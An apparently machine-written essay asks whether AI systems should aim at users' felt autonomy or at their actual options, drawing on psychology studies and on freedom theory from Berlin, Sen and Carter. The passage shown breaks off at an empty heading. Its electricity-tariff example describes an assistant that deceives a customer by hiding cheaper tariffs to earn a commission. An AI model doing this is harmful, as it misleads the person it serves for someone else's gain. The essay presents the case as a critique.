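# Felt Autonomy and Actual Options as Targets for AI Systems

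## The two targets and how they differ

Feeds, search pages and AI assistants now determine much of what people see before they choose, including which posts and products, and which few of several hundred hotels. Most people who build or study these systems want them to respect the user's freedom, but it is less clear what that requires. A system could leave people feeling that they choose freely, or it could keep many real courses of action open to them. The two often go together, but a system can raise one while lowering the other.

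Felt autonomy is a person's sense of choosing freely and of standing behind the choice. Actual options are the courses of action she could take, whether or not she notices or wants them. If she wrongly believes the door to a room is locked, she could leave but doesn't feel free to. If the door really is locked but she is happy to stay, she feels free even though she can't leave.

An AI system has felt autonomy or actual options as its target when its developers choose a number to represent that target and change the system to raise the number. Sometimes they show two versions of a screen to two groups of users and keep the version that scores higher. They can also train the system, using an algorithm that adjusts its internal parameters over many examples. Developers measure felt autonomy by asking people how they feel, and actual options by examining what people could do, which in principle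 doesn't require asking them anything.

### How psychologists measure the feeling

Most work on felt autonomy draws on self-determination theory, a theory of motivation that the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. It holds that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (feeling close to others). In this theory, a person acts autonomously when she acts willingly and endorses what she is doing, even if someone else suggested it.

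The theory's main questionnaire has 24 statements, eight for each need. Respondents rate each one from 1 ("not true at all") to 5 ("completely true") (Van der Kaap-Deeder, Soenens and colleagues, 2020, *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS)*). Four statements measure autonomy satisfaction, including "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake" and "I feel that my decisions reflect what I really want". Another four measure autonomy frustration, such as "I feel forced to do many things I wouldn't choose to do". The two are scored separately because low satisfaction doesn't necessarily mean frustration. For example, a bored pupil may feel little volition in a lesson without feeling that she is acting against her will.

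None of these statements is about how many options the respondent has. The first mentions choice, but she rates her sense of having it. She could truthfully answer 5 to every statement if she had only two options, provided one of them is what she wants.

Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018), in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, applied the theory to technology and came close to explicitly proposing felt autonomy as a target. They call the three needs "always safe targets for design" because, they argue, nobody can feel too willing to act. Their questionnaires cover several levels, from using an app's interface to the user's life as a whole, since an app can satisfy a need at one level and frustrate it at another. A casual game might feel free and absorbing to play while leaving less time for things the player cares about more. A designer using this approach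 therefore still has to decide at which level to increase felt autonomy, and the interface score is much the easiest to collect.

Some scales are also made specifically for AI products. In *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed 328 people videos of someone using eight applications, including a film recommender and a navigation system. Participants rated five statements, such as "The system helped the user make their own decisions". Some saw versions that explained why a suggestion had appeared. Average scores in the four experimental groups ranged only from 3.51 to 3.67 out of 5, and the researchers found no clear overall effect of the explanations. Testing a feature's effect on felt autonomy looks roughly like this, although these participants were judging someone else's autonomy from a video.

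### Choice freedom, autonomy and control

In *Choice freedom*, Botti, Iyengar and McGill (2022) distinguish three things that people often group together as "being in control of your choices." Choice freedom is the independent, intentional selection of a preferred course of action from two or more alternatives. Autonomy is the feeling that the action originates in oneself. Personal control is the feeling that the action will bring about the outcome one wants.

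Their example is a television game show in which a contestant picks one of three closed doors. One door may hide a car and another a goat. Nobody tells the contestant which door to pick, so she probably feels autonomous, but she can't feel much control over what she wins. If she could see behind the doors before choosing, she would have control as well. An earlier experiment by Botti and McGill supports this. Participants either chose an option or received the same one without choosing, and choosing made them more satisfied only when they had enough information to tell the options apart. Adding alternatives that look identical to the chooser may therefore not change how she feels.

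A person can also have choice freedom without much autonomy. Someone picking a thing she needs, and trying to get it right by someone else's standard, tends to feel less free than someone choosing for pleasure. Autonomy doesn't require control. Peters and colleagues point out that people can give up control willingly, as a diner does when she asks a friend to order for her.

In practice, scales for perceived control and felt autonomy overlap. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), a study of AI help in browsing a content feed, measures perceived control with statements like "I could change direction at any time". A user could agree with that and still doubt that she wanted to be scrolling at all. The autonomy scale of Sankaran and colleagues includes a statement about the user being in control. When a company reports that its product makes users feel more autonomous, it is worth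 checking which statements the users rated.

### What counts as an option

For actual options, the basic unit is the option set, the alternatives a person can choose from at a given moment. Some of these options are worth more than others. An option is effective if the person knows about it and can take it without too much expense or effort. A right of appeal that requires a lawyer she can't afford is only a formal option.

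Domestic violence, cultural pressure or deprivation may already have narrowed a user's options by the time she talks to a chatbot, according to *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposed framework for governing humanlike AI. Her choice then looks free but takes place "within a coercive frame", so her agreement is poor evidence of autonomy. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that having the final decision on whether to use AI-generated work does not by itself give a person control over the action that work carries out. For example, she can refuse to send an email an assistant drafted. That is a real option, but it does not establish what else she could have sent.

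Systems also affect choices without changing the available options, through the order of the options, the defaults, the wording and the effort each option takes. Behavioural scientists call this choice architecture. A post about the origins of one paper, *When AI shapes our choices without us noticing*, describes an "autonomy paradox", in which personalised choices make people feel freer while the same personalisation steers them. The argument is conceptual and has no data, but it describes a case where people feel freer, their options stay the same, and something still seems to have gone wrong.

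### What developers optimise today

Few deployed systems aim directly at either target. A recommender system, the software that selects and ranks the items in a feed, first retrieves a set of candidates from a huge catalogue and then scores them, as Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) describe in *Agentic AI*. The social network X (2026) has published how it calculates its score. It multiplies the predicted probability that the user takes each of many possible actions by a weight, then adds the results. Predicted likes, replies and reposts raise a post's score, while predicted blocks, mutes and reports lower it. X cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5.0 in August 2026, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), so a 4% chance of a reply that once added 0.54 to a post's score now adds 0.20. No term in the sum represents felt autonomy or the range of things the user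 could see, although X does mark down repeated posts by one author to keep the feed varied. YouTube moved from clicks to watch time around 2011–2012, which Gamba and colleagues say can be read as a way to stop rewarding misleading thumbnails, to sell more advertising, or both. Some video services also survey their users, and *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats the answers as a more accurate sign of satisfaction than behaviour.

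Developers build an AI assistant by training a language model to predict text, then training it further to give answers that people like. In the standard method, raters compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score *s*. Under the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)), so equal scores mean even odds and a one-point lead means about 73%. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. They may also use thumbs up and down from users, another model's judgements against written principles, or automatic checks such as whether code passes its tests. The preference model measures approval of the answer on the screen. Its scores may reflect some felt autonomy if raters dislike pushy answers, but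 they reflect actual options only so far as raters notice what an answer leaves out, which is hard when both answers leave out the same thing.

### An example with forty flights

Suppose 40 flights fit a traveller's dates. Assistant A shows her three of them and a prominent button marked "change anything". Assistant B shows her twelve, with different airlines, prices and departure times, but no such button. Afterwards, users rate the statement "I felt free to choose the flight I wanted" from 1 to 5. Assistant A averages 4.6 and Assistant B 4.1. Assistant A scores higher on felt autonomy, even though Assistant B showed more of the available flights.

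If the target is felt autonomy, Assistant A did better. The rating is meant to measure that target directly, and a developer comparing the two assistants would keep A.

If the target is actual options, which assistant does better depends on what one counts. Counting flights shown, Assistant B leads by twelve to three. Counting flights on sale, the two are level, since all 40 are available whichever assistant she uses. That seems too generous, because she is unlikely to book a flight she never hears about. Counting effective options is more sensible, but the result then depends heavily on what A's button does. If one press opens the full list with filters that work, A gives her up to 40 effective options and beats B. If each press brings up three more flights, she needs three presses to match B's twelve, and many travellers would probably stop sooner. If the button only reshuffles the same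 three, it may well account for part of the 4.6 without adding any flights. Some formal measures of option sets also take account of variety, because twelve near-identical departures would hardly beat three very different ones.

It's also possible that the half-point gap has little to do with flights. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, gave 44 people help with sliding-block puzzles. The same algorithm generated the help for everyone, but one group got it by pressing a button and the other got it automatically after being idle for a time they had set beforehand. The two groups performed about equally well. The automatic version was rated more helpful, 5.0 against 4.1 out of 7, though the difference was statistically clear only after the researchers controlled for how much help people had used or how far they had got. The study is small and measured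 helpfulness, so it shows little about felt autonomy, but it suggests that how help is delivered can change ratings even when the help itself stays the same.

The traveller has no easy way to learn about the 37 flights that A left out. Researchers face a similar problem. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) measures how AI assistants weigh hotels' reputations when choosing from a set of candidates, but leaves the question of which hotels get into the set for future work.

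Four combinations of feeling and options are possible, and none of them needs an AI system:

| | Many actual options | Few actual options |
|---|---|---|
| **Feels free** | A reader browses a large library and takes home what she likes. | A regular at a café with two dishes on the menu orders the soup she came for. |
| **Does not feel free** | A student with six university offers accepts the one her parents insist on. | A tenant signs for the only flat she can afford, and resents it. |

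The two targets lead to the same result for the reader and the tenant but not for the café regular and the student. A developer trying to increase felt autonomy would leave the café regular alone and try to help the student, while one trying to increase actual options would want a longer menu for the café and see nothing to fix for the student. Neither target settles whether the student would be using her own judgment once she stopped minding her parents.

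That leaves three positions on what AI systems should aim at: felt autonomy, actual options, or people acting on their own values, whatever they feel and however many options they have. The choice depends largely on four disputed questions. Does the feeling of control track real control? Does steering reduce freedom when every option remains? What does satisfaction show once people's preferences have adapted to what is on offer? How do systems behave when developers train them on ratings?

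## The case for aiming at felt autonomy

People who want AI systems to aim at felt autonomy can give four reasons. People who feel autonomous tend to be happier and more motivated. Options that nobody notices or wants do little good. A user can judge better than a designer whether she is free. And asking millions of people how they feel costs a company very little. Supporters can accept that other things matter in life, because they need only claim that a developer who has to pick one number to raise would do best to pick felt autonomy.

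### Wellbeing and motivation

Most of the evidence on wellbeing comes from questionnaires. Vite, Patall and Chen (2024), in *Relationships Between Experiences of Autonomy and Well(Ill)-Being for K-12 Youth*, pooled 90 reports on schoolchildren. Across 74 studies, autonomy satisfaction correlated with wellbeing at r = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.41), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is a respectable correlation, but differences in felt autonomy statistically account for only about 14% of the differences in wellbeing. Autonomy frustration correlated with depression, stress and other kinds of ill-being at r = 0.34 across 17 studies.

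Vite and colleagues' result supports aiming at the feeling in particular, because they left out studies that measured autonomy only as opportunities for choice. Their result therefore concerns the sense of acting willingly, not the number of options a child had. They also found that felt autonomy correlated more strongly with wellbeing in East Asia (0.45) than in the United States and Canada (0.27), which weakens the criticism that autonomy is a Western concern.

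However, the evidence has fairly serious weaknesses. All the data are correlational, and a happy child may feel freer because she is happy. Small studies with weak results also seem to be missing from the literature, so the true correlation is probably somewhat lower.

*Self-Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes* (Hagger and Star, 2026) combined 192 studies of adults, with 93,552 participants. In its model, satisfied needs lead to better motivation, and better motivation leads to better outcomes. With the other needs held constant, workers one standard deviation higher in autonomy satisfaction scored about 0.25 standard deviations higher in intrinsic motivation, which means doing the work because it is interesting or enjoyable. Workers one standard deviation higher in intrinsic motivation scored 0.38 standard deviations higher in wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives about 0.09, so in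 the model this route from felt autonomy to wellbeing exists but is weak. Feeling competent was more strongly linked to intrinsic motivation (0.32) than feeling autonomous was. Here too the data are correlational, 157 of the 192 studies took their measurements on a single occasion, and nearly all the outcomes are self-reported. A worker in a good mood that day may give high ratings on every question, which could inflate the correlations.

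In *Paths to Autonomous Motivation and Well-being*, a study of students in the health professions, autonomy satisfaction strongly predicted autonomous motivation (0.82). Its direct link to wellbeing was not statistically clear, while the links for competence and relatedness were. This result is less damaging to the argument than it looks, because the estimate for autonomy (0.26) was close to those for competence (0.29) and relatedness (0.32), but much less precise.

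Showing that raising felt autonomy makes people better off requires experiments. Botti and colleagues report that people who choose something themselves usually end up in a better mood and more motivated than people who have the same thing imposed on them. Some of the exceptions also support the case for aiming at felt autonomy. In one experiment they review, European American schoolchildren enjoyed a maths task more and did better at it when they picked it themselves, while Asian American children did so when a member of their own group picked it for them. Letting every child choose would have given them all more options but made some of them worse off. In another study in the review, Chinese adolescents who followed their parents' advice felt no less autonomous, so long as they valued the advice and didn't feel forced to take it.

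### One, two, four or six actions

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing what happens to felt autonomy when an AI system removes options. In the experiment, 274 people watched ten short videos of a simulated delivery drone flying by itself. Each video ended in an emergency, such as strong wind or a low battery, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick an action. Everyone saw the same six actions. Some participants could choose any of them, while for others an AI system had greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine rounds exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out, so participants left with a single action had little chance of choosing wrongly.

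People with one action saved more drones and decided faster than those with two, four or six, but they also felt less autonomous. They found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. The groups didn't differ in how much fun they had, which was the measure of motivation.

A developer who looks only at accuracy would choose the one-action version. Measuring felt autonomy reveals a drawback that accuracy misses, which may matter if people have to do such work for years. It also suggests a simple remedy, which is to add a second action. After the fifth round, people with two actions rated their autonomy about 1.0 points higher on a seven-point scale than people with one, and people with six actions rated it about 0.95 points higher, so the four extra actions added nothing measurable. Faas and colleagues also found some sign in the first round that six actions are harder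 to handle than two. If they are, someone counting options would recommend the worse design.

This evidence calls for caution. One of the two statements behind the autonomy score asked participants whether they were "so restricted by the available actions" that they could hardly make their own decisions, which is close to asking how many buttons worked. Among people with at least two actions, each extra point of perceived autonomy also went with about five percentage points more correct decisions, but this doesn't show that feeling autonomous improves performance. Success could easily have produced the feeling, because participants learned after each round whether they had saved the drone, and the other autonomy statement was about being able to prevent crashes independently. The approach also depends on the AI being right. If it had greyed out the one action that worked, the participant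 could not have saved the drone.

The participants could also see the greyed-out buttons. Nobody tested a version that hid the other five actions, but people would plausibly have felt less restricted by it. A developer who wanted a higher autonomy score could try hiding the actions before restoring any of them.

### When more options do harm

The drone experiment suggests that extra options can be useless. Researchers on choice overload go further and claim that extra options can make people less willing to choose or less happy with what they chose. In the best-known study, published in 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. More shoppers stopped at the table with 24, but 30% of those who saw 6 jams bought one, against 3% of those who saw 24. In a second experiment, people chose a chocolate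 from either 6 or 30. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more, though they also found it harder and more frustrating, and they liked their chocolate less (5.5 against 6.3 out of 7).

Choice overload has not held up as a general rule. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with a total of 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged about 7 options and the large ones about 34. The mean effect was virtually zero, though results varied widely between studies. An attempt to repeat the jam study in a German supermarket found no overload.

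Five years later, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations from 7,202 people and came to a different conclusion. They identified four conditions that make overload more likely:

- The set is complex, for instance because no option is clearly better than the rest.
- The decision itself is difficult.
- The chooser is unsure what she wants.
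- She mainly wants to get the choice over with.

Once they took these conditions into account, the overall effect of a larger assortment was statistically significant. The two analyses disagree about the overall effect, but a mean near zero would also result if large sets help people who know what they want and hurt people who don't. Scheibehenne and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which people with clear prior preferences were more satisfied with larger sets. Having to justify the choice may also matter. According to The Psychologist, it was the only factor that increased overload in a series of experiments the same three researchers published in 2009.

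Having too few options can also be a problem. In *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025), more than 2,248 people donated real money to British charities. A longer list of charities increased donations and improved the donors' experience. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, people offered 4 or 16 mental health exercises were more satisfied with their decision than people offered just one exercise, and seemed more likely to do one.

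This evidence counts against an AI system that maximises options by showing the user all of them, but much less against one that keeps them all available. An assistant that lists all 40 flights may not help the average traveller, and it may well hurt one who has no idea what she wants, who is also the traveller most likely to ask an assistant for help. Botti and colleagues review ways to ease overload without removing options, such as sorting them, grouping them into categories or suggesting a default, all of which software does well.

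The evidence on choice overload also supports aiming at felt autonomy less than defenders of that aim might like. The experiments mostly measured satisfaction and whether people chose at all, rather than felt autonomy. Botti and colleagues trace the harm to a loss of personal control over the outcome, but they also cite evidence that people feel freer as the number of options grows. Someone choosing from 30 chocolates might rate their freedom high and the chocolate low. So a developer who aims at felt autonomy could overload people too.

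### Who judges, and what it costs to ask

A defender of aiming at felt autonomy can question whether extra options do any good, even where they do no harm. Suppose a video app has a setting, four menus deep, that shows posts in order of time. A user who has never heard of the setting gets nothing from it, and one who knows about it but has no interest in it gets little more. A developer who counts settings would credit the app in both cases. The defender's doubt seems right for most settings in most apps, but not for every option. A cinema's fire exit is valuable even though few people think about it and none want to use it until there is a fire.

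Counting options also requires someone to decide what to count, as the example of the 40 flights showed, and whether a fifth news source matters as much as a second. At present, that person would usually be an employee of the company that built the system, and their view of which choices matter would become part of it. A woman who reads one newspaper and likes it might reasonably object if an assistant treated her as unfree and tried to correct this. If the developer instead asks her how free she feels, she can answer by her own standard.

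This argument works for questions of value, such as whether the newspaper reader wants a second paper, where she has the final say. It works poorly for questions of fact, such as whether her newsagent stocks one, because she has no special authority on them. People's judgements about choice can also conflict. Botti and colleagues describe a rule of thumb that more choice is better, which people follow even when it leaves them worse off and even after someone has pointed out the drawbacks. In the chocolate experiment, a survey about how enjoyable it was to choose would have favoured the box of 30, while a survey about the chocolate a few minutes later would have favoured the box of 6.

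Felt autonomy is easy to measure by asking people. An app can show one statement from an existing autonomy scale to a random sample of its users. Suppose the ratings run from 1 to 5 with a standard deviation of 1. If 10,000 people rate each of two versions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(1/10,000 + 1/10,000), or about 0.03 points. A company could repeat this every week in every country where it operates, and compare old users with new ones. To find out what those 20,000 people could actually have done, it would need to know about their money, their time and their other apps, among other things.

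A small margin of error doesn't make a felt-autonomy score the right measure. The score depends heavily on when people are surveyed. In the drone experiment, none of the differences in perceived autonomy was statistically clear after the first round, and they appeared only once people had worked under the restriction for a while. A company that surveyed people after their first session would have concluded that greying out five of the six actions did no harm. Because the score is easy to collect, it is also easy to train a system on the ratings directly, which creates other problems.

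### The experience machine and the deceived customer

The philosopher Robert Nozick described the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and scientists give her whatever experiences she has asked for, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While inside, she believes they are really happening. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, as well as have the experience of doing and being them.

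He used the example against the idea that only experiences matter to how well a life goes, but it works at least as well against felt autonomy. Someone in the tank could give the highest rating to every statement on the scale. She would feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things she undertakes, even though she would not actually be undertaking anything.

A defender can reply that people may refuse the experience machine because they distrust the scientists or are attached to the life they already have, and neither reason shows that the feeling is a bad target. She can also say that nobody is proposing to put users in one. A film recommender could aim at felt autonomy without anyone believing that experience is all that matters in life, just as a hospital can aim at shorter waiting times without anyone believing that they are all that matters in medicine.

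The objection also applies without a tank. Suppose an assistant tells a customer that only two electricity tariffs are open to her, when there are nine and four of them are cheaper. The company behind the assistant earns a commission on the two. She compares them carefully, picks the one she prefers and rates "I felt free to choose" 5 out of 5. Her sister lives in an area where there really are only two tariffs. She gets the same message, makes the same comparison and also answers 5.

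The sisters' feelings and scores are the same, so the two conversations count as equally good under any target that depends only on the feeling, however carefully the company words its survey and however many people it asks. Counting effective options doesn't separate the sisters either, since each knows of two. We can see what went wrong only by looking at the seven tariffs that the assistant kept from the first sister.

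The customer reported her feeling accurately, so the problem isn't limited to bad survey questions or careless respondents. She would probably change her answer if she were told one true sentence, unlike the contented slave, who may have lowered his hopes to fit his situation.

### Counting only informed feelings

The natural repair to this view may be to count felt autonomy only when the person knows the relevant facts, or would still feel autonomous after learning them. The philosopher L. W. Sumner placed a similar condition on happiness in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), arguing that satisfaction with one's life contributes to welfare only if it is informed and autonomous.

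The repair gives sensible results in the easy cases. If the customer lowers her rating from 5 to 2 after learning about the other seven tariffs, the original 5 didn't count. If she keeps it at 5, perhaps because she wanted wind power and only her tariff offered it, the lie did less damage to her choice than it seemed to, though it was still a lie. Her sister learns nothing new and stays at 5. The person in the tank would presumably lower her rating a good deal.

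It also makes the target depend on the customer's actual options as well as her feelings. To apply the test, somebody has to find out which tariffs exist, what they cost and which of them the assistant left out, and asking her how she feels won't reveal this. Somebody also has to decide which facts are relevant, because nobody can tell her everything about the electricity market. A tester can't select facts by whether they would change her rating, because he can't know that until he has found them and told her.

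The four arguments for felt autonomy don't all hold for informed felt autonomy. The cheap survey becomes an audit followed by a second survey, which a company could run on a few hundred users but hardly on all of them. Options that the user didn't notice now matter, since the test consists largely of pointing them out. She still decides how much the missing tariffs matter to her, so that part of the argument about who should judge holds, but someone else now chooses what to tell her. The meta-analyses correlated wellbeing with how autonomous pupils and workers felt, whether or not they were correctly informed, so they don't show whether informed felt autonomy correlates with wellbeing more or less closely.

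Information can also disturb felt autonomy for reasons that have little to do with freedom. Someone who hears about 37 flights she didn't see may wonder whether one of them was better, and such regret is a standard explanation for choice overload. Her rating might then fall even if the assistant had picked her three flights honestly and well. A tester could partly control for this by comparing her with people who learn the same thing about a selection they had asked for, but this would add to the expense.

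Even so, informed felt autonomy differs from a count of options. The café regular who orders the soup knows that the menu has two dishes and still feels free, so his sense of freedom passes the test. On this view, facts about options matter only if knowing them changes how free the person feels. I think this is a considerable improvement on the plain feeling, and probably the best form of the view, but it doesn't resolve one version of Nozick's case. Suppose a woman understands exactly what the machine is, plugs in for life with no way out, and would feel just as free if someone reminded her of this every morning. The view implies that she has lost nothing an AI system ought to protect. Anyone who disagrees has to hold that what she can still do matters, even though she no longer wants to do any of it.

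## The case for aiming at actual options, and how options are counted

The woman who plugs into the machine for life has lost nothing that she wants. Whether she has lost any freedom depends on whether we should measure freedom by what a person wants. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that we shouldn't, and people who care more about options than about the feeling of choosing often start from his argument.

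### The contented slave

Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, described negative freedom as the area within which a person can act without other people obstructing her. He rejected the definition that she is free if nobody stops her from doing what she wishes, because a prisoner who wants to leave could then become free by ceasing to want to.

Someone else could also bring this about for her. Suppose a tyrant, or what Berlin calls a "hidden persuader", conditions people until they lose their original wishes and embrace the life he has invented for them. By the definition, he has liberated them. Berlin grants that they will feel free but calls the result "the very antithesis of political freedom". Berlin mentions customers as well as subjects, so he evidently thought the argument applied to companies too.

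The usual example now is a contented slave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains that she can satisfy all her desires, yet we tend to think of slavery as the opposite of freedom. Defenders of negative freedom therefore tend to say that a person is free to the extent that nobody prevents her from doing whatever she *might* want to do. This definition counts options she doesn't currently want, so she can't become freer just by wanting less.

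Some philosophers accept the odd conclusion that one can become freer by desiring less. This view has some merit, since a smoker who loses her craving has gained something that matters. Berlin agreed that self-denial can bring serenity and strength, but he denied that it enlarges liberty.

The argument shows that a person can have everything she wants and feel free without being free, but not how much freedom matters compared with contentment. A developer who thinks contentment is worth more to most users than options they will never take could accept the argument and still aim at felt autonomy.

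### What people are able to do and be

Berlin counted only the obstacles that other people create. The economist Amartya Sen thought this left out too much. In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), Sen describes someone who goes hungry because wages are low, although nobody has stopped her from looking for better work, so her negative freedom may be intact. He adds that many major famines happened when food was fairly plentiful, because groups such as landless labourers could no longer get it. He therefore looks at whether a person is "able to do this or be that", for example to be well nourished or to move about freely.

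This idea became the capability approach. Its supporters distinguish functionings, the things a person does or is, from capabilities, the functionings she could really achieve if she chose to. Ratti and Graves (2025) explain in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* that someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the person fasting can decide to eat.

What a person can do with a resource depends on what the literature calls conversion factors, which include her skills, social norms and where she lives. A bicycle adds far more to what someone can do in the Netherlands than in a desert. Online tutoring can bring lessons to a child in a remote village, but they help her little if she can't read yet or if her family disapproves of girls studying, and a developer who counted only the lessons on offer would miss these limits.

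Sen also criticised how economists value choice. Suppose a shopper can afford any of 50 breakfast cereals and buys muesli. If the shop stops selling the other 49, standard theory says she is exactly as well off as before, because she can still buy the muesli. Sen points out that even if she is no worse off, it doesn't follow that she is as free as before, because how much freedom she has is a separate question from how much it contributes to her wellbeing.

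The capability approach doesn't treat every extra option as an improvement. Ratti and Graves give the example of becoming a hitman, a capability that does nothing for human flourishing. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities and argued that governments should secure a threshold level of each for everyone. A developer who followed her would protect certain options and ignore many others, which seems sensible but requires someone to write the list.

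### Freedom apart from what it is for

The political philosopher Ian Carter thinks freedom also has a value that no such list captures. Interviewed by Costella (2021) in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, he calls it non-specific value, meaning value that doesn't come from the particular things one is free to do. Suppose one library card gives a reader access to the 200 books she will ever want to open, and another gives her access to those and a million more. For Carter, the second card gives her more freedom, which is itself worth something even though she will never want to open the extra books.

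If he is right, it matters how much freedom people have overall, as well as which freedoms they have. He concludes that we have to measure this amount without first deciding what each option is worth, because otherwise we would be measuring the worth of the options instead of freedom. Other liberals, including Ronald Dworkin, deny that freedom is valuable as such. To them, "more freedom" is shorthand for a good list of specific liberties, which they select on other grounds, so they see no need to measure overall freedom.

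Carter's view is politically attractive because it could meet a need the philosopher Michael Garnett describes, for a neutral ranking of option sets that can be used to tell when a person's liberty has got worse. A state with citizens of many religions could use such a ranking without judging whose way of life is better, and a company with users of many religions would want one for the same reason. A neutral ranking would also answer the complaint that counting options lets the company's employees decide which choices matter.

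### Options as insurance

A more practical argument for keeping options open is that people make mistakes about what they want, and so do assistants that choose on their behalf. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes a graduate called Jill who is torn between teaching and civil engineering. Because she doesn't know which she will prefer, keeping the option to teach insures her in case she later finds that she would rather do that. Economists call this benefit the value of flexibility. The option would be worth nothing as insurance if she knew that she preferred engineering and always would.

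An extra option is valuable as insurance if Jill settles her doubts after the option is secured and before she has to choose. Having both careers open helps her much less if she has to commit while still in doubt. So a traveller may benefit more from a shortlist of three flights that she can reopen tomorrow than from a list of twelve from which she must book today. Foster also assumes that the effort of deciding doesn't outweigh the benefit, but it can when there are too many options.

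Felt autonomy is a poor guide to this kind of value, because someone can feel free today about a choice she won't be able to undo next year. But the argument doesn't cover the woman in the machine. We supposed that she would go on feeling free every morning, so an exit would only protect her against something that never happens. To say that she has lost something, one has to rely on Berlin or Carter.

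### Three axioms that lead to counting

A developer who wants to give people more options must be able to tell when one set offers more than another. Berlin doubted that anyone could do this exactly. He wrote in a note to his essay that possibilities are not separate things like apples. He thought the extent of a person's freedom depends on how many possibilities she has, how easy they are to realise, how much they matter in her plan of life, how far other people deliberately open or close them, and what her society thinks of them. He was still confident that the average Swede of his day was freer than the average Romanian.

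Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, assumed as little as possible about the options. They showed that three plausible axioms leave only one way to rank sets of options by freedom of choice, which is to count the options in each set, a principle they call "naive".

Let A and B be option sets. Write A ≽ B if A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ∼ B if they offer the same. The ranking has to be transitive, so if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The axioms are:

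1. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice. For any x and y, {x} ∼ {y}.
2. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. For any two different options x and y, {x, y} ≻ {x}.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare, and neither does removing it again. If z is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}, where ∪ {z} means "with z added".

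The theorem is that a ranking satisfies all three axioms if and only if it ranks sets by size, so that A ≽ B exactly when |A| ≥ |B|, where |A| is the number of options in A.

Foster gives a short proof. Its first step is to show that swapping one option for another never changes the amount of freedom. By axiom 1, {train} ∼ {bus}. By axiom 3, the two sides stay equal if we add a bicycle to both, then a taxi, and so on. A series of such swaps can turn any set into any other set of the same size, so all sets of the same size offer equal freedom.

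Second, an extra option always increases freedom. By axiom 2, {train, bus} ≻ {train}, and by axiom 3 we can again add the same further options to both sides.

Suppose A has five options and B has three. Any three of A's options offer as much freedom as B, by the first step, and A offers more freedom than those three, by the second. So A offers more freedom than B, and the same reasoning works for any two sets of different sizes.

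Relaxing the axioms a little doesn't help much, because the resulting rankings still take no account of what the options are. Foster shows that if we allow an extra option to leave freedom unchanged, the only new possibility is a ranking on which all sets are equally free. If we also drop the part of axiom 3 about removing options, we can count up to some fixed number and ignore any options beyond it. A limit of two would fit the drone experiment, where a second action made people feel more autonomous and four more added nothing measurable.

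### The second bus

That leads to the best-known objection. Suppose a commuter can get to work by train or on a blue bus. Her neighbour can take the blue bus or a red bus, which follows the same route at the same times for the same fare. Both have two options, so if freedom is measured by counting options, they are equally free, and the red bus added as much to the neighbour's freedom as the train added to the commuter's.

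This would matter in practice if a developer rewarded an assistant for the number of options it showed. Airlines often sell seats on the same plane under several flight numbers, so the assistant could list four flights as twelve options without giving the traveller a new destination or departure time.

Counting options ignores their quality as well as their similarity. Foster discusses Sen's example of two sets of three options. Everyone considers the options in one set great, terrific or wonderful, and those in the other bad, awful or dismal. Counting ranks the two sets equally because they are the same size.

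Foster attributes the problem to axiom 1, since once we know what people prefer, it is hard to see why a set containing one wonderful option should rank equal to a set containing one dismal option. In the bus example, though, axiom 3 seems more natural to reject. A person can agree that having only a train is as little choice as having only a blue bus, and still hold that adding a red bus to the train adds more choice than adding it to the blue bus.

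### Counting variety

One repair is to measure how different the options are. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) proposes ranking sets by their range and also considers how to settle conflicts between range and number. For flights that differ only in departure time, the range could be the gap between the first and the last. Flights at 08:00 and 08:05 then have a range of five minutes, while flights at 08:00 and 20:00 have a range of twelve hours. This measure gives little weight to near-duplicates, but adding flights at 11:00, 14:00 and 17:00 to the second pair wouldn't increase its range, although many travellers would be glad of them. That is a reason to consider number too.

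The harder problem is deciding which differences count. Flights also differ in price, airline, legroom and seat colour. Most people would ignore the colour, presumably because hardly anyone chooses a flight by it. A five-minute difference seems trivial too, unless the traveller has a connection to catch. Two newspapers may be nearly the same to a reader who only wants the football results but very different to one who cares about politics. A measure of variety therefore depends on a judgement about what people care about, even if the developer makes that judgement only by choosing which columns go into a database.

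### Counting what a reasonable person might want

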